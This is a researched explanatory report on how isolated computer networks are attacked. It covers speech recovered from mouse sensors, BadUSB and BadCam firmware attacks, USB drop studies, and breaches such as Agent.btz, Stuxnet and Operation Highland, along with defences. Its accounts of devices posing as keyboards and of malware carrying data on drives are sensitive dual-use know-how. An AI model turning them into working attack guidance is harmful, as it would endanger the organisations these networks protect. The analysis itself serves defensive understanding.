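### Speech picked up by a mouse

An optical mouse contains a small camera that photographs the desk thousands of times a second and detects movement by comparing the images. Speech makes a desk vibrate slightly, and the best gaming mice are now sensitive enough to register this as movement. In *Invisible Ears at Your Fingertips*, Fakih, Dharmaji and colleagues (2025) recorded these movements and used machine learning to turn them back into speech, an attack they call Mic-E-Mouse.

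The experiment used recorded speech from a loudspeaker rather than people talking at a desk. The loudspeaker sat in a soundproof box, with a thin surface stretched over an opening above it and the mouse on top. The recordings played at 80 decibels, and the mouse ran at its highest settings. Software recognised 62 percent of spoken digits from the mouse's data, compared with 99 percent from the original recordings. On two other speech tests it scored 42 and 62 percent, compared with 93 and 75 percent for the originals.

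Accuracy fell steeply in less favourable conditions. For spoken digits it dropped from 62 percent at 80 decibels to 54 percent at 70 and 20 percent at 60. The researchers assume that conversations in offices and homes range from 60 to 80 decibels, so at the quiet end of that range the software did only slightly better than the 10 percent expected from guessing. Accuracy was 55 percent with paper under the mouse and 23 percent with cardboard.

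Sixteen volunteers also listened to 32 reconstructed recordings and misheard about 17 percent of the words. This seems much better than the software's scores, but the researchers had selected the recordings. They describe their results as "an upper bound under idealized setups". The mouse must also be nearly still, because normal use drowns out the vibrations. A thick or rigid desk blocks them.

Unlike the lidar attack, this one needs a program on the computer the mouse is connected to. The program does not have to look malicious or have administrator rights, since ordinary software may read mouse movements. The researchers built their recorder into an open-source game. They also describe an attacker breaking into the server of a company whose legitimate design program already sends it mouse data. Websites are not a practical route at present because browsers normally report mouse movements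 only about as often as the screen refreshes, typically 60 times a second, which is far too slow.

On an isolated computer, the program would have no network connection for sending out the recording. The mouse produces about 14,600 bits of data per second, so even a channel carrying 1,000 bits per second would need almost 15 minutes to send each minute of speech. Malicious software could in principle recognise the words on the computer and send only the text, but Fakih and colleagues run that step on the attacker's server and did not test this alternative. The more realistic danger is to confidential conversations near an online computer, in a room where people believe that nothing can record them.

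### The need for an earlier break-in

Critics of this research object that most of the attacks begin after someone has put software on the isolated computer, and often on a watch or phone, and that the laboratory tests use a stationary receiver and little noise. Xiao and colleagues note that some researchers doubt whether attacks on sensors work well outside the laboratory. They found that in most studies the attacker could examine an identical device beforehand, and that some studies assume malicious software on the victim's device.

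The researchers reply that break-ins at isolated sites are documented, and Guri cites Agent.btz and Stuxnet as examples. Attackers can also tamper with hardware or software before delivery, in which case nobody comes back to collect what the malicious code finds. Choi and colleagues add that full control of an isolated computer does not in itself give an intruder a way to get data out.

Staat and colleagues make a similar argument about sending commands in. The makers of Stuxnet revised it several times while it was in use, and an attacker who wants to do the same may not be able to repeat the original break-in. Someone would have to carry in a second infected USB drive, and that route closes once the defenders become suspicious, whereas a radio signal can come from outside the building.

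These replies show that a covert channel would sometimes be useful, but not that it would often be the best choice. An infected USB drive can carry gigabytes in both directions, and known attackers have used USB drives rather than covert channels. A covert channel makes more sense where guards search for drives but let people keep their watches, or where the malware arrived inside new equipment. Metal shielding and bans on personal devices work against many of these channels. An insider willing to carry a receiver into the room could often photograph the screen instead.

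The objection about quiet conditions applies more to some experiments than others. Staat and colleagues worked in an ordinary office building and received data through a wall, and *COVID-bit* kept working while the computer was busy. The smartwatch results are based on very little data, and the mouse attack nearly fails at the volume of a quiet conversation. In all the experiments, the researchers controlled both the source of the signal and the receiving device, which a real attacker could not count on.

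Some of the researchers present their work as an early warning. Nirupam Roy, who worked on the lidar attack, says in Cutlip (2020), *Assistant Professor Nirupam Roy Presents New Wireless Security Research at SenSys 2020*, that it should make manufacturers aware that such attacks are possible. Cutlip adds that infrared sensors in phones and motion detectors might be open to similar attacks. In National University of Singapore (2020), *Robot vacuum cleaners can be used by hackers to ‘spy’*, the team calls for practical ways to prevent them.

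Fakih and colleagues likewise argue that mouse sensors are becoming more sensitive and cheaper every year. Mice precise enough for the attack already sell for under $50. The team notified PixArt, which makes the sensors, and the makers of 26 affected products.

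## Tests of USB peripherals and of the people who plug them in

Most of the experiments on signals and sensors began with malicious software already running on the isolated computer. A USB device can put it there, for example when someone opens a malicious file on a drive or when the device types commands as if it were a keyboard. Security researchers have tested what a device with altered firmware can do to a computer. Others have left USB drives in public places to see how many people open them.

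### How a camera can pass for a keyboard

When someone plugs in a USB device, such as a keyboard, camera or storage drive, it sends the computer a short description of itself, including its maker, model and type. The computer loads the matching software but cannot independently check the description. Karsten Nohl of the German company SRLabs told SC Magazine that a USB device "tells a computer what it is and indicates its capabilities". A device can declare several functions at once. It can also disconnect and register again as something else without anyone unplugging it.

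A computer identifies a USB device by a description that the device's firmware supplies, so someone who rewrites the firmware of a storage drive or a camera can make it register as a keyboard. The computer then treats its keystrokes as the user's, which lets the device start programs, copy files or install malware with the rights of whoever is logged in. Espionage groups have long carried malware into isolated networks as files on USB drives, but a fake keyboard works without anyone opening a file.

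### BadUSB

Nohl and Jakob Lell demonstrated this attack, which they called BadUSB, at the Black Hat security conference on 7 August 2014. Dark Reading's *When Good USB Devices Go Bad* reports that they reverse-engineered and altered a USB device's firmware in less than two months. SRLabs' *USB peripherals can turn against their users* adds that an altered device can pose as a network adapter and redirect the computer's traffic. An altered drive can detect that a computer is starting up and run a small virus before the operating system loads.

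Many common USB chips, including those in storage drives, had no protection against reprogramming. According to *The Fundamental Insecurity of USB* (Schneier, 2014), manufacturers did not sign the firmware, so a device could not reject altered code. An altered drive could therefore infect a computer, and malware on that computer could alter the next drive plugged into it.

Antivirus software reads the files on a drive but not its firmware. Reinstalling the operating system does not help either, because the drive holding the installer may be altered too. SRLabs concluded that infected computers and their USB devices "can never be trusted again".

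SRLabs did not release its altered firmware. Other researchers published attack code about two months later, according to ADSecurity's *BadUSB* (2014). Criminals have used the method too. The Hacker News' *Linux-Based Lenovo Webcams' Flaw* reports that the FBI and the security company Mandiant have warned about FIN7, a criminal group that mailed malicious USB devices to American organisations. FIN7 sent devices it had already prepared, so the victims could have avoided the attack by not plugging them in, but that precaution does not protect against a device that is already plugged in.

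### BadCam

In August 2025 Jesse Michael and Mickey Shkatov of the security company Eclypsium demonstrated BadCam, an attack that makes two Lenovo webcams, the 510 FHD and the Performance FHD, act as other USB devices. Both webcams run Linux on a chip from the Chinese company SigmaStar, and Linux has a standard feature that lets a machine act as a USB keyboard, storage disk or network adapter when connected to another computer. According to Eclypsium (2025), the webcams accepted new firmware without checking who had made it, and an altered camera could keep working as a camera.

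An attacker could alter a webcam and then send it to the victim or attach it to the victim's computer. An attacker who had already broken into a computer over the internet could also remotely reprogram the webcam attached to it. The camera could then infect the computer again even after the owner wiped it and reinstalled everything.

Lenovo rated the flaw as medium and described an attacker with "physical access". The severity score of 6.8 out of 10 in OpenCVE's *CVE-2025-4371* (2025) rests on the same assumption. Both leave out an intruder who already controls the computer and can use the flaw to turn a temporary break-in into a lasting one. But a BadCam attacker still needs either the camera or control of a computer it is plugged into, so the flaw does not give a stranger on the internet a way into a clean computer.

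Eclypsium warns that an altered camera could also attack any computer it is later connected to. This matters most for isolated computers, because an office might move a webcam from an online computer to an isolated one. The typed commands could not download anything there, so the camera would have to supply the malware itself. Eclypsium adds that some USB peripherals have Wi-Fi or Bluetooth, which an attacker might also be able to use. Such a peripheral could connect an isolated computer to the outside.

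Eclypsium reported the flaw to Lenovo on 21 March 2025, and Lenovo published its fix, version 4.8.0, on 8 August, the day of the talk. Owners have to download and run the update themselves. Lenovo's notice does not include instructions for checking whether someone has already altered a camera.

The test proves that the attack works on two models, but not that anyone uses it. On 19 August, CISA recorded no known exploitation, according to GCVE (2025), but that was only 11 days after publication, and security software would have difficulty finding an altered camera. Eclypsium suspects that other webcams on similar hardware have the same flaw, but says this needs further research.

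### Earlier attacks on attached cameras

Brocker and Checkoway showed in *iSeeYou* that attackers could weaponise an ordinary USB device already attached to a computer. They did it with the iSight camera that Apple built into its computers until roughly 2008. About a decade later, Eclypsium wrote that, to its knowledge, nobody had shown this before, but that claim is too broad.

Any program running on the Mac could replace the firmware of its iSight camera. Brocker and Checkoway used this to record video while the camera's indicator light stayed off. They also ran malicious software inside a virtual machine on the Mac, which reprogrammed the camera to act as a keyboard and type a command into the Mac itself, outside the virtual machine. The camera then returned to its normal state, removing the evidence.

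The researchers had to give the virtual machine access to the camera and run their software there with administrator rights. They also note that a false keyboard gets no feedback on whether its typing is working. A person at the screen may notice the typing and interrupt it with the keyboard or mouse. Any device that imitates only a keyboard has the same weakness.

Nohl and Lell had also anticipated much of BadCam. The summary of their talk, Black Hat's *BadUSB* (2014), promised a demonstration of a "self-replicating USB virus", and SRLabs named a computer's built-in webcam among the parts that malware might infect. SRLabs also took apart two cheap webcams. In *Webcams*, it judged one "most likely vulnerable" because its firmware sat on a rewritable chip, but it did not report altering the firmware.

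Unlike the Apple attack, BadCam persists in the camera. The iSight had no permanent storage for its firmware and received a fresh copy from the Mac when it started, whereas the Lenovo webcams store their own. The Hacker News makes the narrower claim that BadCam was probably the first such attack on an attached device that runs Linux, which the earlier work does not contradict.

### Dropped drives at the University of Illinois

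All these attacks need someone to plug something in, except the remote rewriting of a device that is already attached. Security testers had long boasted that people would connect any USB drive they found, but no peer-reviewed research had tested this claim. Tischer, Durumeric and colleagues (2016) tested it in *Users Really Do Plug in USB Drives They Find* by dropping 297 drives at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign in late April 2015.

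Eight students left the drives at 30 places, including car parks, corridors, classrooms and pavements, in the morning and the afternoon. Some drives were plain, and others had keys attached, a return address, or a label reading "confidential" or "final exam solutions". The file names matched the type of drive, such as a CV and holiday photos on the personal ones. Each file was really a web page that loaded an image from the researchers' server, so the researchers could tell that someone had opened it.

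People opened files on 135 drives, or 45 percent, and removed 290, or 98 percent, from where the students had left them. The paper therefore puts the attack's success rate between 45 and 98 percent, since someone could have connected a drive without opening a file. The maximum should be about 86 percent, because finders returned 54 drives and the paper describes 36 of these as never connected to a computer. A figure of 48 percent also circulates, which comes from the title of a blog post by one of the researchers, *Concerns about usb security are real* (Bursztein, 2016).

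Someone opened the first file less than six minutes after a student dropped the drive. Half of the opened drives were opened within 6.9 hours, which leaves a security team little time to react. On the second day, people posted about the drives on Facebook and Reddit and warned others not to connect them, but finders continued to do so.

Tempting labels made little difference. Finders opened 50 percent of both the "confidential" and the exam drives, 53 percent of those with keys and 45 percent of plain ones. Only a return address seemed to lower the rate, to 29 percent, probably because finders could contact the owner without opening the drive. The difference between drives with a return address and plain ones was not statistically significant.

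Of the 62 people who completed a survey, 68 percent said they had wanted to return the drive and 18 percent mentioned curiosity. They answered after learning that they had been part of a test, so they may have overstated their good intentions. The paper argues that curiosity often outweighed the wish to return the drive, because nearly half of finders first opened a holiday photo rather than the CV, which was more likely to contain an address. Its table supports this less clearly. On the personal drives with detailed data, 13 of 33 finders opened a photo and 14 opened the CV.

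Of the respondents, 68 percent had taken no precautions. Ten had scanned the drive with antivirus software, which would not have detected altered firmware. Five had protected their own computer by using another one. One of them wrote, "I sacrificed a university computer," which protected the respondent but put the university at risk.

### The ethics of the experiment

The people who picked up the drives did not know they were in an experiment, and the researchers chose file names to deceive them. The university's ethics board approved the study in advance, and the researchers also worked with the university's lawyers and police. The files ran no code. Opening one displayed a description of the experiment, contact details for the researchers and the board, and a way to withdraw. The researchers paid people $10 to take the survey and let them keep the drives.

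Of the 135 people who opened files, 77 did not agree to provide detailed data. The researchers counted them in the total but excluded them from further analysis. Excluding them respects their choice but makes the findings about motives less certain, because people who agree to explain themselves may differ from those who do not.

### Drops in other places and workplaces

Other tests have produced very different rates, partly because they counted different things. *One in six US employees who find lost USBs use them* (Mureșan, 2015) reports a test in American public places by CompTIA, a technology industry association. Paperjam's *The red USB key* describes a 2025 test in Luxembourg by Clusil, an association of information security professionals. *Is this your USB?* (2025) covers a large university, two government agencies and a non-profit organisation.

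| Test | Drives dropped | What the testers counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois campus, 2015 (Tischer and colleagues) | 297 | Someone opened any file on an online computer | 45% |
| Four American cities, 2015 (Mureșan) | 200 | Someone opened a file, then followed its link or emailed its address | 17% |
| Luxembourg, 2025 (Paperjam) | 240 | Someone opened one particular document | 16% |
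| University, two government agencies and a non-profit, 2025 (*Is this your USB?*) | 235 | Someone activated the harmless tracker on the drive | 8.5% |

Clusil takes the similarity between its 16 percent and the 17 percent in CompTIA's American test as a sign that ten years of warnings have changed nothing. But the CompTIA test required an extra step after opening the file, so more than 17 percent may have opened one. The tests also took place in different countries. Clusil's own result is uncertain too, because BSidesLuxembourg's *Spreading malware with USB keys* (2026), the announcement of a talk on what seems to be the same experiment, gives 250 drives and a success rate of about 20 percent.

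The 8.5 percent result (20 of 235 drives) is the most useful for workplaces, because the test included three organisations that were not universities. It does not show how many of the 20 drives were at the government agencies. The researchers also put up 110 posters with harmless QR codes, and people scanned each one an average of 6.8 times. People considered the USB drives more dangerous than the codes, so warnings about USB drives may have had some effect.

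An attacker needs only one success, so even a low rate can be enough. At 8.5 percent per drive, ten drives would give a 59 percent chance of at least one activation, if each finder acted independently. Dropping more drives also makes someone more likely to notice. One organisation in the Luxembourg test found several identical drives on its site. Within 45 minutes it had called an emergency meeting, warned its staff, isolated the drives, copied their contents and locked everything in a safe.

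In an older American test, the Department of Homeland Security left discs and USB drives outside government buildings and contractors' offices, according to The Next Web's *US Govt. plant USB sticks in security study* (2011). Of the people who picked one up, 60 percent plugged it into an office computer. This figure is much higher than the rates in the table, but it is a share of finders, not of all the drives dropped, so they cannot be compared directly.

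These tests are good evidence that some people will connect an unknown drive, but they do not show how often people would do so at a power station or a military base, or how often a drive would reach an isolated computer. In Illinois the file had to load an image over the internet, so the researchers could not have detected a drive opened on an isolated machine. Most survey respondents were students, and the study does not report how many drives went into university computers. At a secure site, guards may search people for drives and staff may have stricter instructions.

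Opening a file also would not necessarily lead to a break-in. Windows no longer automatically runs programs from a USB drive, so an ordinary malicious file would need a software flaw or a further mistake by the user. A drive that poses as a keyboard only needs to be plugged in, so the 45 percent in Illinois is a minimum for that attack. It leaves out people who connected a drive but opened nothing.

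### Signed firmware

The most direct protection against BadCam is for the manufacturer to sign its firmware cryptographically and for the device to reject unsigned code. Brocker and Checkoway recommend combining this with permanent storage for the firmware, a chip that can refuse reprogramming, and a rule that only administrators may send updates. Strong protection requires all of these measures. The chip in the iSight accepted new firmware no matter what code it was running, so Apple could not have fixed this with an update.

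Brocker and Checkoway wrote an addition to the Mac operating system that blocked attempts to rewrite the firmware of existing cameras. It stopped ordinary programs, but malware with administrator rights could have removed it.

Firmware signatures also protect only genuine devices. An attacker can buy or build a malicious device that doesn't check them, and Eclypsium found an $11.99 circuit board that hobbyists have turned into a BadUSB tool. Buyers cannot tell by looking at a webcam whether it checks its firmware, so this protection depends largely on manufacturers.

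### Lists of allowed devices

Organisations can set their computers to accept only certain kinds or models of USB device. This works well against an ordinary found drive, because the computer will not open it. It works less well against a device with altered firmware, because the computer compares the list with the description that the device itself sends. SRLabs warned in 2014 that attackers could easily get around generic lists of this kind.

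Brocker and Checkoway showed that a device's stated identity proves little. A Mac normally displays a prompt to press a few keys when someone connects an unfamiliar keyboard. The researchers altered a camera to copy the identity of an Apple keyboard, so the prompt never appeared. A list that allowed Apple keyboards would have accepted the camera too.

A stricter version ties each socket to one kind of device, so that a keyboard does not work in the camera's socket. ADSecurity describes this as a partial remedy that gives up the convenience of USB. It would stop a camera from acting as a keyboard, but not an attacker who could plug a fake keyboard into the keyboard's socket.

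### Blocked ports

Disabling USB ports protects staff who would otherwise plug in a stranger's drive. Professional Security describes a small test in which a visitor asked staff at various organisations to open his CV from a USB stick. Staff at four of the six government organisations plugged it into a computer. Staff at the other two also wanted to help, but their ports were disabled, so they asked him to email the CV instead.

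The email would have given an attacker another chance to deliver a malicious file, so blocking the port only moved the risk to email. Blocking ports is more effective on an isolated computer, which has no email. Its owner still has to bring in updates and documents, and so needs rules for handling removable media. Many keyboards and mice also use USB, and a built-in webcam may connect through USB inside the case, where blocking the outer ports does not affect it.

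Training alone is unlikely to be enough. An analyst whose job was to watch for attacks opened one of the Luxembourg drives after sending his manager a photo of it, but before he knew what to do with it. In Illinois, the people who connected drives knew about as much about computer security as others at the university. Since most said they wanted to find the owner, an employer could give people an easier way to do that, such as a lost-property desk that passes unknown drives to the IT department.

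## How isolated networks have been breached

In 2008, an infected USB drive carried a worm, which is malware that copies itself from machine to machine, into classified networks that the US Defense Department kept separate from the internet. Removing the worm took nearly 14 months.

### Agent.btz

The worm Agent.btz, named by the Finnish security company F-Secure, had circulated on the internet for months when it turned up on the military computers of a NATO government in June 2008. In October, analysts at the US National Security Agency (NSA) noticed a signal coming from inside a classified American network. The worm was trying to contact its controllers for instructions on which files to take and how to send them. It had infected the network that the Defense and State departments use for secret material, and another that carries top-secret intelligence. *Cyber-intruder sparks massive federal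 response* (Nakashima, 2011) gives the fullest account of the breach, based on interviews with two dozen current and former officials and others who knew about the operation.

Agent.btz copied itself onto any USB drive plugged into an infected computer, and from the drive onto the next computer. Windows's autorun feature started a program on a drive as soon as someone plugged the drive in. The worm was not sophisticated. *Insiders Doubt 2008 Pentagon Hack Was Foreign Spy Attack* (Shachtman, 2010) describes it as a variant of a three-year-old worm that the security company Symantec had rated a "very low" risk.

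The NSA team reasoned that a worm that signalled for instructions might also accept them from the NSA. Within a day of briefing the government's leaders, the team had tested a server that recognised the signal and sent the worm a command to shut down. Technicians still had to take infected computers offline, clean them and reformat their hard drives. General Kevin Chilton, who led US Strategic Command, asked how many machines they were responsible for and could not get an answer in over a month.

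The Defense Department banned USB drives worldwide in November 2008 and relaxed the ban in February 2010. Officers in the field objected to the ban because many of them used the drives to download combat imagery and share reports. The breach also strengthened the case for US Cyber Command, which began operating in May 2010.

It is still unclear who carried the worm in. William Lynn, then deputy defense secretary, gave the first official account in a magazine article, *Defending a New Domain* (Lynn, 2010). He wrote that a foreign intelligence agency had put the code on a drive that someone inserted into a military laptop at a base in the Middle East. According to *Lynn* (Garamone, 2010), a military press report of a speech he gave soon afterwards, the person who inserted the drive was using it to move data from the unclassified network to the classified one.

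Officials gave Nakashima a less definite version a year later. They thought an American in Afghanistan, where most of the infections occurred, had probably used a drive in an internet café and then in a classified computer. They had collected thousands of drives, many of them infected, but never identified the first. Quartz's *A 2008 Russian hack on the US was way crazier* summarises a third version, from a 2016 book by the journalist Fred Kaplan, in which Russian agents supplied infected drives to shops near NATO's headquarters in Kabul and waited for an American to buy one.

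In the café version, the infection could have been accidental, since the worm was already spreading on the internet. The shop version describes a planned attack on the US military. Lynn insisted to Shachtman that the worm was "tied to a foreign intelligence service" but would not explain the evidence. Officers who had worked on the clean-up were unconvinced, and some of Nakashima's sources suspected organised crime in Russia.

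Lynn's article says only that data "could be transferred" to foreign servers. Officials told Nakashima that they had found no evidence that the worm had reached its controllers or passed on any documents. The classified networks had very few connections to the internet, so most of the worm's signals could not get out. Agent.btz crossed into the isolated networks but probably failed to send any data out, and its attempts to do so led to its detection.

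### Drives bought in local markets

In an interview excerpted by the news aggregator Drudge Retort, Henkel, a former member of the US Air Force, says pilots used to save part of a mission plan on a CD, finish the plan on a classified computer, and then put the same disc in the aircraft. The disc held navigation data and information about threats. When pilots switched to USB drives, according to Henkel, they kept the routine and did not realise that malware could write itself onto a drive along the way.

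The drives often came from local shops, including some in Kabul, because bringing American equipment into the country was harder than buying locally. Henkel would ask vendors for 100 drives at a time. He says that enemies of the United States noticed and began selling infected drives to the vendors. He was 22 and very junior, and nobody listened when he told majors and colonels that they were breaking the rules.

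This is one person's recollection from many years later. It makes Kaplan's version more plausible but does not connect any particular drive to the 2008 breach. It is better evidence of why people kept using the drives. The planning system required people to move data between classified and unclassified machines, and the officers who would have had to stop the practice depended on it.

The problem also continued after the ban. In September 2011, security software found a virus that recorded every keystroke of pilots flying Predator and Reaper drones. It may have spread on removable media, according to F. E. Warren Air Force Base's *Flash media possible cause of Predator Drone Virus* (2011).

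### Stuxnet

The Stuxnet worm, which became public in 2010, did physical damage without needing instructions from outside. Dark Reading's *USB Devices the Common Denominator in All Attacks on Air-Gapped Systems* describes how operatives inserted a USB device containing the worm into a Windows computer. The worm exploited a flaw in how Windows handled shortcuts, the small files that open another file or program, so its code ran without anyone opening anything. The attack destroyed numerous centrifuges, the spinning machines that enrich uranium, at Iran's Natanz plant.

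Dark Reading repeats the widespread belief that American and Israeli teams led the operation. The person who carried the drive need not have belonged to either team. Because the flaw ran the code automatically, an engineer could have carried the drive in without knowing it was infected.

Agent.btz needed instructions on what to steal, whereas Stuxnet's developers built the sabotage into the worm. Stuxnet also collected details of projects made with Siemens Step 7, software for programming industrial controllers, according to SecurityWeek's *17 Malware Frameworks Target Air-Gapped Systems for Espionage*. For this reason, ESET counts Stuxnet as an espionage tool as well as a weapon in its comparison of 17 sets of malware.

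### What the 17 toolsets had in common

ESET's 2021 comparison defined malware for air-gapped networks as malicious software that sets up a hidden offline channel between an isolated computer and the attacker, either in both directions or only outwards. This would exclude a program that entered on a drive, destroyed data and reported nothing. The definition does not mention USB drives, so a toolset that used sound or radio could have qualified.

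All 17 toolsets relied on USB drives and attacked Windows. At least 13 used malicious shortcut or autorun files, either to infect the first isolated computer or to spread from there to others. Microsoft had fixed more than ten critical flaws in the handling of shortcuts over the previous decade. ESET researcher Alexis Dorais-Joncas told Dark Reading that many of the toolsets exploited flaws that already had fixes. Isolated computers are particularly exposed to such flaws because someone has to bring each update to them by hand.

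These attacks did not need BadUSB-style altered firmware. ESET also mentioned "alleged sightings" of covert signals like those in the laboratory experiments, but knew of no publicly analysed case.

Known groups built seven of the toolsets. APT28, which broke into office phones and printers in 2019, built USBStealer. A sample of it dates from 2005, which makes it older than Stuxnet. DarkHotel built two, and Tropic Trooper, Goblin Panda, Mustang Panda and Equation Group built one each. Dark Reading describes Equation Group as probably affiliated with the NSA.

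The origin of another seven, including Stuxnet and Agent.btz, is less clear. The last three are known only from the Vault7 leaks, documents that WikiLeaks published and attributed to the CIA. The documents describe tools in use from 2013 to 2016, but ESET has never found a copy of any of them.

ESET attributes all 17 to advanced persistent threats, the security industry's term for well-resourced groups that often work for a government. An ordinary business therefore has reason to worry more about its online computers than its isolated ones.

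### Remote operators and people on site

Most of the toolsets are what ESET calls "connected", meaning the attacker can work remotely. The attacker first infects an online computer, usually through an email attachment, a link or a worm on a USB drive. Malware on that computer infects each USB drive that someone inserts, and sends the attacker any data the drive brings back from the isolated computer.

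The attacker depends on employees to carry the drive in and back out, which they may do as part of their normal work. Dorais-Joncas gives the example of an administrator who downloads a software installer on an infected computer, copies it to a drive, and then takes the drive from one isolated machine to another, infecting them all.

With the rarer "offline" toolsets, which involve no online computer, a spy or collaborator prepares the drive, plugs it into the isolated machine, starts the malware and later recovers the stolen files. The Hacker News (2021) names Brutal Kangaroo, EZCheese and ProjectSauron as examples. Dorais-Joncas calls one version, in which someone gets direct access to a machine, copies files and leaves, "the James Bond scenario". The malware in such attacks does not try to survive a restart, because the operator does not intend to come back.

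About half of the 17 toolsets only send data out, so the attacker cannot contact the malware once it is on the isolated computer. The developers decide in advance what it will do, which is usually to list what is on the system and steal certain files. They cannot correct a mistake or change the target afterward. Such malware is probably enough for an attacker who knows what kind of document to look for.

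A two-way toolset can also carry commands in on the drive, so the attacker can examine the first results before deciding what to do next. Each exchange requires an employee to carry the drive there and back, which may take days or weeks. Most two-way toolsets supported only a few commands, such as stealing files whose names match a pattern or running a particular program from the drive.

### GoldenJackal

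In 2024 ESET described two more toolsets, both from GoldenJackal, a little-known espionage group. The group used one against a South Asian embassy in Belarus from August 2019, and the other against a government organisation in an EU country between May 2022 and March 2024. ESET considers it unusual for one group to build two such toolsets within five years. It cannot say which country, if any, GoldenJackal works for. A phrase in the code may point to Russian-speaking developers, but ESET has low confidence in this clue.

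In ESET's reconstruction of the embassy attack, malware on a computer with internet access copied itself onto a USB drive when someone inserted one. On the isolated computer, the malware probably took the name and icon of a folder that the user had recently changed, so that the user would click on it. Clicking installed a program that ESET calls GoldenDealer, which saved a list of the computer's programs and users to the drive.

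After the drive returned to the online computer, the copy of GoldenDealer there sent this information to the attackers, who could reply with more programs. When the drive was next plugged into the isolated computer, those programs started without a click because GoldenDealer was already running there. Every 15 minutes, each copy tried to connect to the internet to work out whether its computer was online or isolated. GoldenDealer also marked the drives, and exchanged data only through those that had been plugged into both kinds of computer.

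ESET never found the program that copied itself onto the drives or the one that must have copied files from the isolated computer. It inferred both partly from GoldenJackal's later tools. It does not know how the group first got into the embassy. On the online computer, it did find another GoldenJackal tool that took files from USB drives and sent them to the attackers, which is fairly good indirect evidence that documents left the isolated computer this way.

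### SnakeDisk and Ruby Jumper

In August 2025, IBM found a USB worm that it named SnakeDisk and attributed to a China-aligned group. The group overlaps with Mustang Panda, which built one of the 17 toolsets ESET examined. SnakeDisk runs only on devices with a public internet address in Thailand, and it installs a backdoor, a hidden means of remote control, that attackers had already used there. IBM suggests the group may be trying to get into air-gapped systems, because government networks often include them.

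There is little evidence that SnakeDisk was meant to reach isolated networks. An isolated computer has no public internet address, so the worm as IBM describes it would apparently fail its own address check and not run there. The attackers may have meant the check only for the first, online computer, but SnakeDisk may also be an ordinary worm for spreading between online machines. IBM does not name an isolated network that SnakeDisk reached.

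Ruby Jumper, a campaign by a North Korean state-backed group, was clearly designed to cross an air gap. *APT37 Adds New Capabilities for Air-Gapped Networks* (Park, 2026) describes the campaign, which the security company Zscaler discovered in December 2025. The victim opens a malicious shortcut, which displays an Arabic translation of a North Korean newspaper article about the Palestinian-Israeli conflict while the malware installs itself. Two of the programs it installs deal with USB drives.

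One program hides the files on a drive and replaces them with shortcuts of the same names. A user who plugs the drive into another computer and tries to open a document starts the malware instead. The other uses the drive to carry commands in and stolen files out, keeping both in a hidden folder that imitates the Windows recycle bin. The attackers can also install a program that records keystrokes, sound and video, but it sends its data over a network connection, so it would be of little use on an isolated computer.

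Park does not name any isolated network that the campaign breached. A file needed to infect a second computer was empty when the malware first installed it, and Park thinks the attackers filled it later, by hand or by a remote command. The report is therefore strong evidence of the group's abilities and intentions, but not of a successful breach.

### Counterfeit drives in the Japanese army

A recently reported case in Japan provides more direct evidence of infection, although it may not have been a targeted attack. The Ukrainian report *Китайські флешки зламали військові системи японської армії*, from 24 Канал, relays a Nikkei Asia investigation. In February 2025, staff at a regional army headquarters in Itami, near Osaka, noticed a computer behaving strangely and traced malware on it to a USB drive. The army then checked nearly 480 computers and found more than 50 infected. Nearly half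 of those were on isolated systems that held top-secret data.

Ishikawa prefecture had passed the drives to the army in March 2024, after the January earthquake on the Noto peninsula, but investigators could not establish where they had been bought. The malware ran automatically when someone connected a drive, and an unnamed army official did not know why virus checks had missed it.

The drives were cheap Chinese counterfeits with memory cards in place of the usual chips. The sellers had reprogrammed them to show a capacity of one terabyte when they held at most 240 gigabytes. American specialists linked the malware to Chinese hackers, and it had appeared in earlier attacks in Vietnam and Australia. But security experts think the drives could also have been infected through carelessness in a factory. Nikkei's journalists read more than 8,400 customer reviews of popular drives on Amazon and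 found 25 complaints, 23 of them on the American site, about new drives that arrived infected.

The army reported that no secret data had leaked, reasoning that the malware could not send anything over the internet. But malware can also take data out on USB drives, as all 17 toolsets that ESET studied did, and the army had used infected drives for almost a year. To rule out a leak, investigators would need to know whether this malware could save files to a drive and whether any of the drives were later plugged into an online computer.

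### Whether ESET's findings still hold

The newer cases fit ESET's main findings. All involve USB drives, none involves a covert signal, and the espionage tools all attack Windows.

| Case | How the code starts | Evidence that it reached an isolated computer |
|---|---|---|
| GoldenJackal, Belarus, from 2019 | Probably by a user clicking on a program disguised as a folder | Fairly good, though ESET did not find every component |
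| SnakeDisk, 2025 | On a device with a Thai internet address | None; IBM infers the aim |
| Ruby Jumper, found in 2025 | By a user clicking on a shortcut disguised as one of their own files | No breached network named, but the tools are built for it |
| Japanese army, 2024–25 | Automatically when someone connects the drive | Strong; the army found the malware on isolated machines |

The 75 percent figure for shortcut and autorun files is harder to update. Ruby Jumper uses shortcuts, but GoldenJackal's fake folder was probably a program, and four cases are too few for a new percentage. The attackers in these cases have not needed a new kind of flaw in Windows, because users will often open a file that looks like their own work, which starts the malware.

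### Operation Highland

In June 2026 the security company Sygnia described intruders who had broken into a network that had no internet access, without using a USB drive. Sygnia calls the case Operation Highland and attributes it to Velvet Ant, a Chinese espionage group. The oldest traces date from 2016, so the group may have been inside for almost ten years. The Czech website Volný cites a median of 122 days for victims to discover espionage intruders.

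Volný describes how intruders broke into a web server that was open to the internet and set it to forward certain requests to a second server inside the organisation, which they had also altered. The second server passed the requests to a program that logged in to a machine in the isolated part of the network and ran commands there. An ordinary-looking web request from anywhere in the world could therefore start a program on a computer with no internet connection.

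The intruders then altered the software that checks passwords on Linux, the servers' operating system. Sygnia found nine versions of one altered component. Some accepted a secret login, while others recorded the names and passwords of legitimate users. The group also replaced the programs administrators use to log in to other machines with versions that recorded every command. Resetting passwords did little good while the intruders controlled the software that checked them, according to The Hacker News (2026).

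The lack of internet access also hampered the defenders. According to SecurityBrief UK, most machines in the affected segment could not download clean copies of the altered software, and the servers ran several versions of Linux, each of which needed matching parts. Installing the wrong part could have locked the administrators out. Sygnia therefore built a replica of the environment and tested the repairs there first.

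ThaiCERT's *Operation Highland Discovered* (2026) accurately describes the network as isolated from direct internet connectivity. It was a segmented network, not an air gap as Volný calls it, because servers that could reach the internet were connected to servers that could reach the isolated machines. Its protection depended on every server on that path.

An outsider may be able to reach a computer that cannot open a web page. To find out, the owner has to check which machines can connect to it, then which machines can connect to those, and so on until the chain ends or reaches the internet. An administrator's laptop or a backup server could complete the chain, just as a web server could. If the chain reaches the internet, an attacker can send commands and receive results in seconds, without waiting for someone to carry a USB drive to and from the computer.

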